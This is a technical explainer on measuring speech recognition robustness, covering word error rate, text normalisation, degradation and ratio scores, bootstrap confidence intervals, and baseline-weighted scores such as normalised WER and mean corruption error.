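# Normalised word error rate and output stability as measures of speech recognition robustness

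## Word error rate and the problem of comparing recognizers under noise

Normalised word error rate and output stability measure how well speech recognition holds up under noise, echo and other disturbances of the sound. A speech recognizer is a program that turns recorded speech into text. Researchers usually grade one by its word error rate (WER), roughly the number of words it gets wrong for every hundred words spoken. A WER from noisy recordings depends both on how good the recognizer was without noise and on how much harm the noise did. Several scores exist to separate the two. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans Noguero and colleagues, 2024) proposed an influential group of them along with a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing recognizers. All of these scores are based on plain WER and share its quirks.

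### Counting the errors

A scoring program lines up the recognizer's output with a reference transcript, normally one that a person has written or checked. It then finds the smallest number of one-word changes that turn the reference into the output. A change can be a substitution (one word for another), a deletion (a word missing from the output) or an insertion (a word that nobody spoke). Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, give the usual formula:

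WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference. Here is an invented railway announcement with one error of each kind:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | the | train | to | Leeds | leaves | from | platform | nine | at | noon | – |
| Output | the | train | to | Leeds | leaves | – | platform | five | at | noon | today |
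| Error | | | | | | D | | S | | | I |

Three errors against ten reference words give a WER of 30%. The substitution sends a traveller to the wrong platform, while the extra "today" is probably harmless, but each adds ten percentage points. Li and Ray (2026) make the same point in *mu-bench*, a benchmark of phone calls to an automated banking agent. Against the reference "this is a cat", the outputs "this is the cat" and "this is a cap" both have a WER of 25%, but only "cap" changes the meaning.

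### From one sentence to a test set

A test set holds hundreds or thousands of utterances. Shah and colleagues follow the common practice of pooling, which divides the total number of errors across all utterances by the total number of reference words. If a two-word utterance contains one error and an eighteen-word utterance contains none, the pooled WER is 1/20, or 5%. Averaging the two separate WERs, 50% and 0%, gives 25%. Averaging gives every utterance equal weight regardless of its length, so short commands affect the result far more than they do under pooling.

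WER can also exceed 100%, because nothing limits the number of insertions. If a recognizer outputs six wrong words for a two-word command, it has made two substitutions and four insertions, for a WER of 300%. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) reports WERs above 100% for the smallest model of Whisper, OpenAI's family of recognizers, after training on clean Javanese speech. The model's WER was 148.9% when the noise had ten times the power of the speech, and 121.8% when the noise had a hundred times the power. An empty transcript scores 100%, since every reference word counts as a deletion, so by WER this model did worse than a program that outputs nothing. WER also makes the louder noise look less harmful than the quieter noise.

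Some evaluators cap WER before averaging it. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on speakers with a motor speech disorder. They limited each utterance's WER to 100% so that a few outputs with very high error rates would not dominate the average. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it can give a missed sentence and an invented paragraph the same score, and the resulting average should not be compared with a pooled WER.

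WER can be averaged again across datasets. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that ranks systems by their average WER across datasets and listed 86 systems in March 2026. In its main English track, three hours of TED talks therefore count as much as a hundred hours of financial meetings. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) object to relying on any single average. Of two recognizers with the same WER, they would almost always prefer the one whose errors vary less from recording to recording, because its worst case is easier to predict.

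### Text standardisation

If the reference reads "set an alarm for seven thirty" and the recognizer writes "Set an alarm for 7:30.", a scorer that compares the raw text counts errors even though the transcript is correct. Evaluators therefore standardise the case, punctuation and numbers in both texts before counting errors. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation and capitals, turn "zero" into "0", unify spelling and delete fillers such as "um". Their rules closely follow those that Radford, Kim and colleagues published with Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). The Whisper rules cut WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the references, such as a space inside every contraction. Radford and colleagues warned that the rules might favour Whisper over other recognizers, because they had developed them by inspecting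 Whisper's own outputs.

The choice of rules can change a score substantially. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) scored the same 691,648 machine transcripts in 52 languages with three tools. The mean WER was 43.4% with the conventional rules of a popular scoring library, 39.6% with the Whisper rules and 35.7% with their own tool, which also doesn't count differences like "setup" and "set up" as errors.

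Standardisation can also create errors. Kacprzak and Fraś give the reference "One hundred, two, one, one." and the output "100, 2, 1, 1.", which a reader would call correct. The Whisper rules first strip the commas, then turn the spelled-out reference into the single number 10211, while the output becomes four words. One substitution and three insertions against one reference word give a WER of 400%. Turning number words into digits can also reduce N, so each remaining error raises the WER by more.

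Small distortions in WER can change the ranking of recognizers whose scores are close. Kacprzak and Fraś ran one Whisper model on English speeches from the European Parliament in two set-ups, plain and with a prompt that encouraged it to spell numbers out. Against spelled-out references, the prompted set-up had the lower WER, 8.38% against 8.46%. After they converted the numbers in both the references and the transcripts to digits, the plain set-up had the lower WER, 7.87% against 8.36%. By contrast, when Alsayegh and Masood rescored their systems with numbers spelled out instead of written as digits, WER moved by at most 0.7 points and the ranking did not change.

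Better normalisation rules do not fully solve the problem, because the right form sometimes depends on what the user wanted. *Preference-ASR* (2026) describes a recognizer that correctly writes "22nd" as instructed but loses credit when the scorer rewrites it as "twenty second". Li and Ray instead used a large language model, which is given the reference and rewrites the output in the same style. Of the 20,357 outputs that differed from their references as written, the Whisper rules reconciled 23.2% and the language model 49.3%. However, in a sample that people had rated, the language model rewrote 4.6% of the significant errors into correct text.

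Any robustness score that divides by the clean WER is sensitive to small differences in it. Radford and colleagues report a WER of 2.7% for Whisper large-v2 on the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, while Shah and colleagues list 3.9% for the same model on clean LibriSpeech. Different text rules probably account for part of the gap, since Shah and colleagues describe removing only punctuation and capitals, but the two teams may also have run the model with different settings. The 1.2-point difference hardly matters beside a noisy WER of 40%, but it is nearly half of the 2.7% clean WER.

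### Testing with controlled disturbances

To measure the effect of noise, a tester needs the same speech with and without it. Shah and colleagues recommend starting from clean recordings with accurate transcripts, so that existing flaws in the audio do not distort the result. The tester then applies a perturbation, a controlled change to the sound that does not alter the words, and runs the recognizer on both versions. Perturbations include added noise, echo, filtering and changes in speed.

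Shah and colleagues apply each perturbation at four grades of severity. Their echo delay ranges from 125 milliseconds at the mildest grade to one second at the strongest, and their sped-up speech ranges from 1.25 times to twice the normal rate. The grades only rank the strengths of a single perturbation. Grade 3 echo is not necessarily as hard to transcribe as grade 3 speeding up, which is a problem when averaging over both.

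For added noise the grade is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the speech relative to the noise in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (power of speech / power of noise)

At an SNR of 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 10 dB ten times, and at 0 dB the two are equal. At negative values the noise is stronger, as in the Javanese results above, which come from −10 and −20 dB. Shah and colleagues test at 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. For everyday noises, they pick a random recording for each utterance, trim or repeat it to the right length, scale it to give the chosen SNR and add it to the speech.

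Adding noise after the speech is recorded gives the tester full control but makes the test somewhat less realistic. People in a loud room raise their voices and speak differently, which is known as the Lombard effect. Aksënova and colleagues point out that artificial mixing leaves this effect out.

The ranking of recognizers can change with the SNR. Radford and colleagues added either white noise or pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech, some also on other data. At 40 dB, where the noise is faint, many of the 14 had a lower WER than Whisper. In pub noise below 10 dB, all 14 had a higher WER than Whisper. A claim that one recognizer is better in noise therefore means little unless it specifies the type of noise and the SNR.

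### Recognizers A and B

Take two invented recognizers. Both transcribe the same clean recordings, and then the same recordings with the same noise at the same SNR.

| | Clean WER | Noisy WER |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer A | 2% | 8% |
| Recognizer B | 10% | 18% |

In noise, recognizer A makes 80 errors per thousand words and recognizer B makes 180, so A is the better choice for transcribing noisy audio. Judging which one the noise harmed less also requires their error rates in quiet, which are 20 per thousand words for A and 100 for B. Noise added more errors to B, but it quadrupled A's errors and did not quite double B's, so the answer depends on whether harm is measured by the number of errors added or by the proportional increase.

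The noisy WER is the right measure for choosing a recognizer for a known setting, such as a counter in a busy station, provided that the test audio resembles that setting. The recognizer's performance in a silent studio hardly matters there, and neither does the share of that performance it keeps under noise. Other factors, such as delay, also matter. Aksënova and colleagues imagine one system with a WER of 1.5% and a delay of 2.5 seconds, and another with a WER of 1.6% and half the delay, and note that the faster one would be the better choice in many settings.

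It is harder to tell whether a training method makes a recognizer robust, because the ranking of two models can change with the noise level. In *ASR Under Noise*, the smallest Whisper model had a WER of 60.4% on clean Javanese after training on clean speech, and 65.1% after training with noise mixed in. At 0 dB, the clean-trained version had a WER of 101.5% and the noise-trained version 90.9%. The noise-trained version did better at 5 dB and below and worse at 10 dB and above. Testing under a single mild condition would make the method look like a failure, but tests across the whole range show that it gives up some accuracy in quiet for a slower decline in noise.

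Two recognizers are much easier to compare under noise when they have the same WER on clean speech. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper large-v2 and a version of wav2vec 2.0, a recognizer from Meta, both scored 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech. On recordings of dinner parties, Whisper's WER was 25.5% and the other model's was 65.8%. A difference in clean LibriSpeech accuracy can't explain that gap. But dinner parties differ from audiobooks in vocabulary and manner of speaking as well as in noise, so the gap doesn't measure noise robustness alone. Such closely matched pairs are also rare.

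Training can also lower WER without improving recognition. *asr_eval* (2026) describes a Whisper model whose WER on a Russian test set improved by about 3% after further training on the same collection. The improvement disappeared when the references allowed several acceptable spellings. The model had apparently learned the transcribers' habits, which gave it an advantage that text standardisation had not removed.

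### Three responses and one overworked name

One way to address this problem is to compare a recognizer's noisy WER with its clean WER, by subtraction or division. When a test covers many perturbations and severities, another is to weight each condition by its difficulty, so that errors under mild disturbance count for more than errors under a disturbance that nearly every recognizer handles badly. A third is to repeat the test with fresh random noise of the same kind and level and measure how much the WER or the transcript changes. This measures output stability, which a single noisy WER cannot measure.

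Researchers use the term "normalised WER" for different calculations. Li and Ray use it for WER calculated after text standardisation, which is unrelated to noise. The March 2024 preprint of *Speech Robust Bench* divides a recognizer's WER by the WER of DeepSpeech, an older recognizer, under the same disturbance. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 instead divides the recognizer's WER by an estimate of how much the disturbance degrades speech quality. Normalised WER values from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same recognizer on the same audio.

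## Formal analysis: comparing a recognizer with its own clean error

Three simple measures compare a recognizer's clean WER with its noisy WER. WER degradation (WERD) is the difference between the two, and the error ratio divides one by the other. Accuracy retention compares the recognizer's accuracy in noise with its accuracy in quiet.

WERD = noisy WER − clean WER

Error ratio = noisy WER / clean WER

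Accuracy retention = (100 − noisy WER) / (100 − clean WER)

Recognizer A's WER rises from 2% to 8%, and recognizer B's rises from 10% to 18%. The scores disagree about which of them the noise harmed less:

| | Recognizer A | Recognizer B | Less harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WERD | 6 points | 8 points | A |
| Error ratio | 4.0 | 1.8 | B |
| Accuracy retention | 93.9% | 91.1% | A |

Shah and colleagues use WERD. Developers often prefer a percentage change, which is the error ratio minus one. For example, the model card of NVIDIA's *parakeet-tdt-0.6b-v2*, a recognizer released in May 2025, lists the change from an average WER of 6.05% in quiet to 20.26% in heavy noise as −234.66%, where the minus sign means worse performance. The error ratio here is about 3.3.

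### What each score assumes about noise

Each score defines equal harm differently. Suppose the noise did equal harm to A and B.

Under WERD, noise harms recognizers equally if it adds the same number of errors per hundred words to each. It added six percentage points to A's word error rate, so equal harm would raise B's from 10% to 16%. This would fit noise that produces errors of its own, for instance by making recognizers insert words during pauses.

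Comparing recognizers by error ratio means assuming that noise multiplies the errors a recognizer already makes. Noise quadrupled A's errors, so B's error rate should rise from 10% to 40%. The assumption makes some sense if a recognizer that makes many errors in quiet also has many words that it only just gets right, because a little noise would make it get those words wrong.

Under the accuracy retention model, noise makes a recognizer lose a fixed share of the words it would otherwise get right, and words that were already wrong stay wrong. Of every 100 words, A got 98 right without noise and lost 6 of those, or 6.1%. If B lost the same share of its 90 correct words, its WER would rise to 15.5%.

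B's actual noisy WER is 18%. That is worse than 15.5% or 16% and far better than 40%, so only the error ratio favours B. The same three thresholds settle the matter for any other noisy WER that B might have had:

| B's noisy WER | Accuracy retention favours | WERD favours | Error ratio favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15.5% | B | B | B |
| 15.5% to 16% | A | B | B |
| 16% to 40% | A | A | B |
| Above 40% | A | A | A |

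The order of the columns holds for any pair of recognizers, as long as noise raises both WERs, because the other two scores are functions of WERD:

Error ratio = 1 + WERD / clean WER

Accuracy retention = 1 − WERD / (100 − clean WER)

For a given WERD, a lower clean WER makes the error ratio worse and accuracy retention better. The error ratio therefore favours the more accurate recognizer least, and accuracy retention favours it most. When both clean WERs are below 10%, the divisor in accuracy retention is between 90 and 100, so accuracy retention rarely conflicts with WERD. The serious conflicts are between the error ratio and the other two measures.

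Accuracy retention treats 100 minus WER as the share of correct words, so it turns negative when the noisy WER exceeds 100%. For the small Whisper model trained on clean Javanese, it is −123% at −10 dB, which makes no sense as a share of words that remain correct.

NVIDIA's figures allow a rough check of the three assumptions. The company ran its recognizer on eight test sets, mixing in music and other noise at the same SNRs each time. Three of the sets show the spread at −5 dB:

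| Test set | Clean WER | Noisy WER | WERD | Error ratio | Accuracy retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean (audiobooks) | 1.69% | 11.82% | 10.1 points | 7.0 | 89.7% |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speech) | 5.95% | 14.23% | 8.3 points | 2.4 | 91.2% |
| AMI (meetings) | 11.16% | 36.57% | 25.4 points | 3.3 | 71.4% |

If one of the assumptions were right, its score would stay roughly constant down the table, but none of the three does. For one recognizer at one SNR, WERD ranges from 8.3 to 25.4 points over the eight sets, the error ratio from 2.3 to 7.4, and the share of correct words lost from 8.8% to 28.6%. The largest value of each score is about three times the smallest. This is a weak test, because the sets also differ in vocabulary, microphones and the noise already in the recordings, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

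The conflict between A and B also appears in real data from the audiobooks and the meetings. WERD shows that noise harmed the meetings more, while the error ratio shows that it harmed the audiobooks more. The conflict depends on the noise level. At 10 dB the error ratio was 1.1 for the audiobooks and 1.3 for the meetings, in agreement with WERD, but at 0 dB it was 2.6 for the audiobooks and 2.3 for the meetings. Some researchers avoid choosing an assumption by measuring effective robustness. They fit a line to the usual relation between clean and noisy accuracy across many recognizers, then score each recognizer by its distance from that line.

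The ratio also depends on whether the WERs are averaged before or after dividing. NVIDIA's average WER at −5 dB is 3.3 times its average clean WER, but the average of the eight separate ratios is 4.4, because the sets with the lowest clean WERs have some of the highest ratios. Both figures are legitimate summaries. The order doesn't matter for WERD, since the average of the eight differences and the difference of the two averages are both 14.2 points.

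### Clean error rates near zero

Because the error ratio equals one plus WERD divided by clean WER, it grows without limit for a fixed positive WERD as clean WER approaches zero. If noise raises a recognizer's WER by six percentage points, the ratio is 2.5 for a clean WER of 4%, 13 for 0.5%, and 61 for 0.1%. If the recognizer made no errors in quiet, the ratio is undefined.

This can make an improved recognizer look less robust. Suppose A's developers reduce its clean WER from 2% to 1% and its noisy WER from 8% to 6%. Its WERD falls from 6 points to 5, but its error ratio rises from 4 to 6. As recognizers improve on easy recordings, error ratios tend to rise even where performance in noise is also improving.

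Scoring differences can also distort the error ratio. Suppose that the gap between Whisper large-v2's two published clean WERs, 2.7% and 3.9%, comes entirely from harmless formatting differences, and that these add the same 1.2 points in noise. A noisy WER of 12% under the first scorer would then be 13.2% under the second. The WERD is 9.3 points and accuracy retention is about 90% under both scorers, but the error ratio drops from 4.4 under the first to 3.4 under the second, which makes the recognizer look more robust.

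Subtracting the clean WER has the advantage of cancelling any error that the scorer adds equally to both conditions, including errors caused by mistakes in the reference transcripts. It does not remove an error that affects only one condition. For example, if a recognizer's training data included the clean test recordings, its clean WER may be misleadingly low, which raises both its WERD and its error ratio.

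### Uncertainty from a small number of errors

A clean WER of 2% on a test of 1,000 words means 20 errors, but the count would vary with another 1,000 words of the same kind. A common starting point for estimating this variation is the Poisson assumption that errors occur independently at a constant average rate. The standard deviation of the count is then its square root, about 4.5. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 8.8 errors, or 44% of 20. A's true clean WER could therefore plausibly be anything from 1.1% to 2.9%. Even if its noisy WER were exactly 8%, its error ratio could be anywhere between 2.8 and 7.1.

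The noisy count is also uncertain, but its relative margin is smaller, at 22% for 80 errors. If the two counts are independent, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately √(1/20 + 1/80), or 0.25. That gives A's error ratio a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 6.5. For B, with 100 and 180 errors, the interval is 1.4 to 2.3.

A's interval is very wide because its ratio has a small denominator, but it does not overlap with B's. On a test of this size, it is therefore fairly safe to say that noise multiplied A's errors by more than B's. WERD separates the two less clearly. Its intervals are 4.0 to 8.0 points for A and 4.7 to 11.3 points for B, and the 2-point difference between the estimates has a margin of error of 3.8 points. The finding that noise added fewer errors to A could easily be due to chance.

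The relative margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of errors. A tester needs about 384 errors to measure a clean WER to within 10% of its value. A better recognizer needs a longer test to produce that many errors. The test takes 3,840 words at a WER of 10% and 19,200 at 2%.

All these margins are probably too narrow, because real errors come in clusters. One speaker with an unfamiliar accent or a bad microphone might account for half of A's 20 errors, and a new sample might contain no such speakers or three.

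### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming that errors follow a Poisson or any other particular distribution. The tester treats the test set as a stand-in for all the speech it might have contained, draws many new test sets from it at random, and measures how much the score varies between them. Bisani and Ney described its use for speech recognition in 2004, and RWTH Aachen's *BootLog* is a free program that computes bootstrap intervals.

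The ordinary version draws single utterances, which breaks up the clusters. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, proposed drawing whole blocks of related utterances instead, such as everything one person said. They designed the method to compare two recognizers on the same audio, but the same steps work for one recognizer on clean and noisy versions of the same audio:

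1. For each utterance, count the reference words, the errors on the clean version and the errors on the noisy version.
2. Group the utterances by speaker.
3. If there are 40 speakers, draw 40 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the utterances of every speaker drawn.
4. Add up the counts and compute the WERD and the error ratio for this new test set.
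5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The procedure is paired because each draw supplies both the clean and the noisy errors for the same speakers. A speaker who mumbles raises both counts, so part of the effect cancels. Taking the middle 95% of the results directly also suits the error ratio, because draws with very few clean errors tend to give it a long upper tail. Liu and Peng prefer this method to a symmetrical margin when the results are so lopsided.

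They checked the method on simulated error counts, where they knew the true difference between two recognizers. Each test had 3,000 utterances of 100 words, and they ran 1,000 tests for every setting. When errors were independent, the ordinary and blockwise bootstraps both worked, and about 94% of their 95% intervals contained the true difference. When utterances came in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.4 within each block, only 41.2% of the ordinary intervals contained it, compared with 95.9% of the blockwise intervals. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduced the ordinary bootstrap's coverage to 78.1%. In real recordings of meetings, where one recognizer's WER was 1.80 points below the other's, resampling by utterance gave an interval of 1.67 to 1.94 points, and resampling by block gave one about twice as wide, from 1.51 to 2.09 points.

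A later paper, Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, gives intervals for a relative difference as well as an absolute one. The test compared two recognizers on clean LibriSpeech, which has 2,620 utterances from 40 speakers:

| | Value | 95% interval by utterance | 95% interval by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER of the first recognizer | 3.77% | 3.54 to 4.00 | 3.33 to 4.23 |
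| Change in WER with the second | −0.52 points | −0.67 to −0.35 | −0.71 to −0.32 |
| Relative change | −13.8% | −17.4 to −9.6 | −18.0 to −8.9 |

Resampling by speaker doubled the width of the interval for a single WER but widened the other two intervals by only about a fifth. The two recognizers evidently had high error rates on many of the same speakers, and pairing removed most of that shared variation. Pairing may help less when comparing clean and noisy speech. For example, noise could increase errors much more for soft voices than for loud ones, and then the speakers most affected by noise would not be the ones with the most errors in quiet.

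Choosing the blocks requires judgement. Liu and Peng worried that treating all of a speaker's utterances as related makes the intervals too wide, so they split each speaker's utterances into smaller groups by sentence similarity. This turned 40 blocks into 822 and gave an intermediate interval of 3.41 to 4.14 for the first recognizer's WER. The split assumes that errors on two very different sentences from the same person are independent. That is hard to accept when an accent or a microphone causes the errors, and harder still when all of the person's speech is also noisy, so whole speakers are the safer blocks for a robustness test.

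The method's mathematical guarantee holds as the number of blocks grows without limit, but the test sets that Shah and colleagues use have few speakers: 40 for LibriSpeech, 16 for TED talks, 16 for meetings and 8 for dinner parties. An interval calculated from only eight speakers is itself a rough estimate. Errors can also cluster by noise recording. One of the benchmark's noise collections has only 51 test recordings for LibriSpeech's 2,620 utterances, so each recording would be used about 50 times.

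To test whether noise harmed A less than B, the tester should compute both recognizers' WERDs for each draw of speakers and record the gap between them, rather than only check whether their separate intervals overlap. If the interval for the gap excludes zero, the ranking is probably not due to which speakers were in the test.

This pairing is impossible when the clean and noisy recordings contain different speech. For recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, Shah and colleagues compute WERD by subtracting a recognizer's WER on clean audiobooks from its WER on those recordings, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the sound.

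### Recognizers that already fail

Subtraction has the opposite bias to division, because it makes recognizers that are already inaccurate in quiet look more robust. A program that always outputs nothing has a WER of 100% in both quiet and noise. Its WERD is therefore zero and its error ratio is one, the same scores as a recognizer that noise does not affect. A recognizer that gets only 40 words in a hundred right in quiet can lose at most those 40, so its WERD cannot exceed 40 points unless noise makes it insert extra words.

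Shah and colleagues' LibriSpeech results contain a less extreme case. Their summary score, for which lower values are better, is normalised WER degradation (NWERD), which divides WERD by an estimate of how much the perturbation lowers speech quality.

| Recognizer | Clean WER | Average NWERD |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 0.6b | 1.8% | 6.1 |
| wav2vec2-large, self-trained | 1.8% | 12.6 |
| DeepSpeech | 15.1% | 31.5 |
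| mms-1b | 15.4% | 10.1 |

The multilingual recognizer mms-1b is more robust than the self-trained wav2vec2 model as measured by NWERD, but it makes more than eight times as many errors on clean speech. The wav2vec2 model's clean WER is 13.6 points lower, so its noisy WER would be higher only if the perturbations raised its WER by over 13.6 points more than they raised that of mms-1b.

That very probably did not happen in any category of perturbation. The largest gap was in white noise, where wav2vec2 had an NWERD of 17.1 and mms-1b had one of 7.0. NWERD is larger than WERD on the benchmark's scale for nearly every perturbation, so this gap of 10.1 should correspond to fewer than 10.1 points of WER. Someone who chose mms-1b for its robustness would most likely get worse transcripts in both quiet and noise. The same is true of TED talks, where mms-1b has a clean WER of 30.2% and an NWERD of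 9.4, compared with 13.5% and 17.0 for wav2vec2.

The high clean WER of mms-1b does not alone explain its low NWERD, since DeepSpeech has nearly the same clean WER and three times the NWERD. When two models have equal clean WERs, the three scores in this family must rank them the same way in a given noisy condition, so comparisons between such pairs are the most trustworthy in the table. They show that mms-1b withstands perturbation much better than DeepSpeech, and that Parakeet withstands it better than wav2vec2. The comparison between mms-1b and wav2vec2, however, depends on the choice of score.

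Subtracting clean error also affects comparisons between recognizers with closer scores. Shah and colleagues name Whisper large-v2 as the most robust English recognizer they tested. Its average NWERD on LibriSpeech is 3.5, slightly better than the 4.0 of a larger Parakeet model. But Parakeet's clean WER is 1.6% and Whisper's is 3.9%, so Parakeet probably made fewer errors on the perturbed audiobooks overall. Whisper's lower published WER suggests that most of its clean errors may be formatting mismatches. If they are, the raw comparison is unfair to Whisper, and subtraction corrects for this.

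### The case for plain noisy WER

Noisy WER is enough for choosing a recognizer for a known setting. It also avoids a flaw in all three scores, which a developer could improve by making a recognizer worse on clean speech. A recognizer with a clean WER of 4% and a noisy WER of 8% makes twice as many errors as A in quiet and the same number in noise, so it is no more accurate in either condition. Yet it does better on all three scores, with a WERD of 4 points against A's 6, an error ratio of 2 against 4, and an accuracy retention of 95.8% against 93.9%.

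Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument about language models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They suggest that measuring robustness separately may deserve less attention, because robustness mostly follows from being good at the task. They asked nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, presenting each question in 24 ways that varied the wording, the number of worked examples, the amount of random clutter and the randomness of the output. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed. A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure.

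Speech recognizers show a similar tendency. Shah and colleagues found that models with a lower clean WER generally also degraded less under perturbation. This finding is stronger than it looks, because chance errors in clean WER work against it. WERD subtracts clean WER, so if chance made a recognizer's clean WER too high, its WERD would be too low.

But a strong overall trend doesn't help much in choosing between two similar systems. Much of the 92.4% reflects differences between datasets, whose average accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%, so it largely shows that models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones. On one reading-comprehension dataset, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found two models from the same family that were within a point of each other in accuracy, but one answered 78% of the questions consistently and the other 56%. Similarly, the speech recognizers Parakeet and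 wav2vec2 have the same clean WER but a twofold gap in NWERD. The text study also used only mild changes that left the whole question readable, whereas loud noise can remove the information a recognizer needs.

Measures of change are also useful for diagnosis. NVIDIA's Canary had the best average WER on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but Shah and colleagues ranked it fifth for robustness. They used the WERD for each perturbation to trace much of this weakness to echo, real room acoustics and changes of speed and pitch. Canary's developers could not have told from a single WER on perturbed speech which of these to work on, or whether the errors were already there on clean speech.

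Publishing the clean and noisy WERs together is sensible because readers can compute all three scores from them but cannot recover both WERs from any one score. NVIDIA's model card reports both for every test set and SNR, but it does not list errors by speaker, which readers would need to work out how certain the differences are.

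## Formal analysis: weighting conditions by difficulty

*Speech Robust Bench* tests each recognizer in 114 scenarios, and combining the results into one score means deciding how much each scenario counts. Improvement in a plain average depends mostly on progress under severe disturbance. Cutting WER from 80% to 70% in loud noise lowers the average five times as much as cutting it from 4% to 2% in faint noise, although the second change halves the errors. Dividing each WER by a measure of its condition's difficulty gives the easier conditions more weight. The score then depends on how the tester measures difficulty, and Shah and colleagues have used two quite different measures.

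### Mean corruption error in image recognition

The method comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-C by damaging photographs in 15 ways, including blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, at five severities each. A program has to name the object in each photograph, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide every program's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential image recognizer from 2012:

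Corruption error = (program's error rates summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates summed over the same five)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7.

AlexNet's weights are fairly even. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rates, which range from 56.5% for changed brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels). A mistake on a brightened photograph therefore counts at most 1.6 times as much as a mistake on a photograph with any other corruption. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by these rates gives its actual error rates, which average about 61%, compared with 79% for AlexNet. The ratio of these plain averages is 77%, almost the same as the mCE.

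Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each program's clean error first:

Relative corruption error = (program's increase over its clean error, summed over severities) / (AlexNet's increase, summed over severities)

This is the image counterpart of dividing one recognizer's WERD by another's. It spreads the weights much further apart. Changed brightness adds only 13 percentage points to AlexNet's clean error of 43.5%, while impulse noise adds 49, which is 3.8 times as much. It also changes how ResNet-50 compares with AlexNet. ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes on damaged photographs, but its relative score works out at about 105%, meaning that the damage raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the change in relative robustness between the two generations of network negligible.

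A baseline's error rates are valid only for the images on which they were measured. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways, so anyone who uses AlexNet's published error rates must also use the matching images. The paper also reports the unweighted average error beside the mCE, so readers can see whether the weighting affects the results.

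### DeepSpeech as the baseline

In their March 2024 preprint, Shah and colleagues replaced AlexNet with DeepSpeech, which had learned from 960 hours of audio:

NWER (2024) = average over all conditions of (recognizer's WER / DeepSpeech's WER)

A condition here is one perturbation at one severity. An NWER of 0.5 means the recognizer's WER was, on average, half of DeepSpeech's. If DeepSpeech's WER is 20% in a mild condition and 80% in a severe one, each extra point of WER raises a recognizer's NWER four times as much in the mild condition.

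Shah and colleagues advise against a baseline that makes fewer errors as the corruption gets worse, because it would give more weight to errors made under more severe corruption. The small Whisper model trained on clean Javanese, for example, had a WER of 148.9% at −10 dB and 121.8% at −20 dB. If it were the baseline, errors in the louder noise would count 1.2 times as much as errors in the quieter noise.

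### How the baseline can decide the winner

Take two more invented recognizers, P and Q, and test them in one easy and one hard condition.

| | WER, easy | WER, hard | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer P | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Recognizer Q | 10% | 40% | 25% |

Q has the better plain average. A baseline with a WER of 20% in the easy condition and 80% in the hard one gives P a score of (5/20 + 50/80) / 2, or 0.44, and Q a score of 0.50, so P wins. A different baseline can reverse this:

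| Baseline's WER (easy, hard) | P's score | Q's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 80% | 0.44 | 0.50 | P |
| 40%, 60% | 0.48 | 0.46 | Q |
| 100%, 100% | 0.275 | 0.25 | Q |

P and Q do not change from row to row. P's WER is 5 points lower than Q's in the easy condition and 10 points higher in the hard one, so P ranks ahead of Q whenever a point in the easy condition counts more than twice as much as one in the hard condition. This happens if the baseline's WER is more than twice as high in the hard condition as in the easy one.

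AlexNet's error rates for different kinds of damage never differ by a factor of two, so P could not beat Q on any pair of them. DeepSpeech's error rates could differ by more. Its WER on clean audiobooks is 15.1% in the benchmark's later results, so if a mild perturbation barely affected it and a severe one made it fail on nearly every word, the weights would differ by a factor of more than six.

The choice of baseline can change the ranking of programs. A baseline that is always wrong gives the same ranking as the plain average, as in the last row of the table. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. This is true if the aim is only to put all programs on a common scale, since every program's error rates are divided by the same numbers.

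The baseline affects the ranking here because the score averages the ratios. Summing the errors before dividing gives P a score of (5 + 50) / (20 + 80), or 0.55, and Q a score of 0.50. The 40% and 60% baseline also sums to 100, so it gives the same scores. With a ratio of sums, the choice of baseline cannot change the ranking, because every recognizer's total is divided by the same number.

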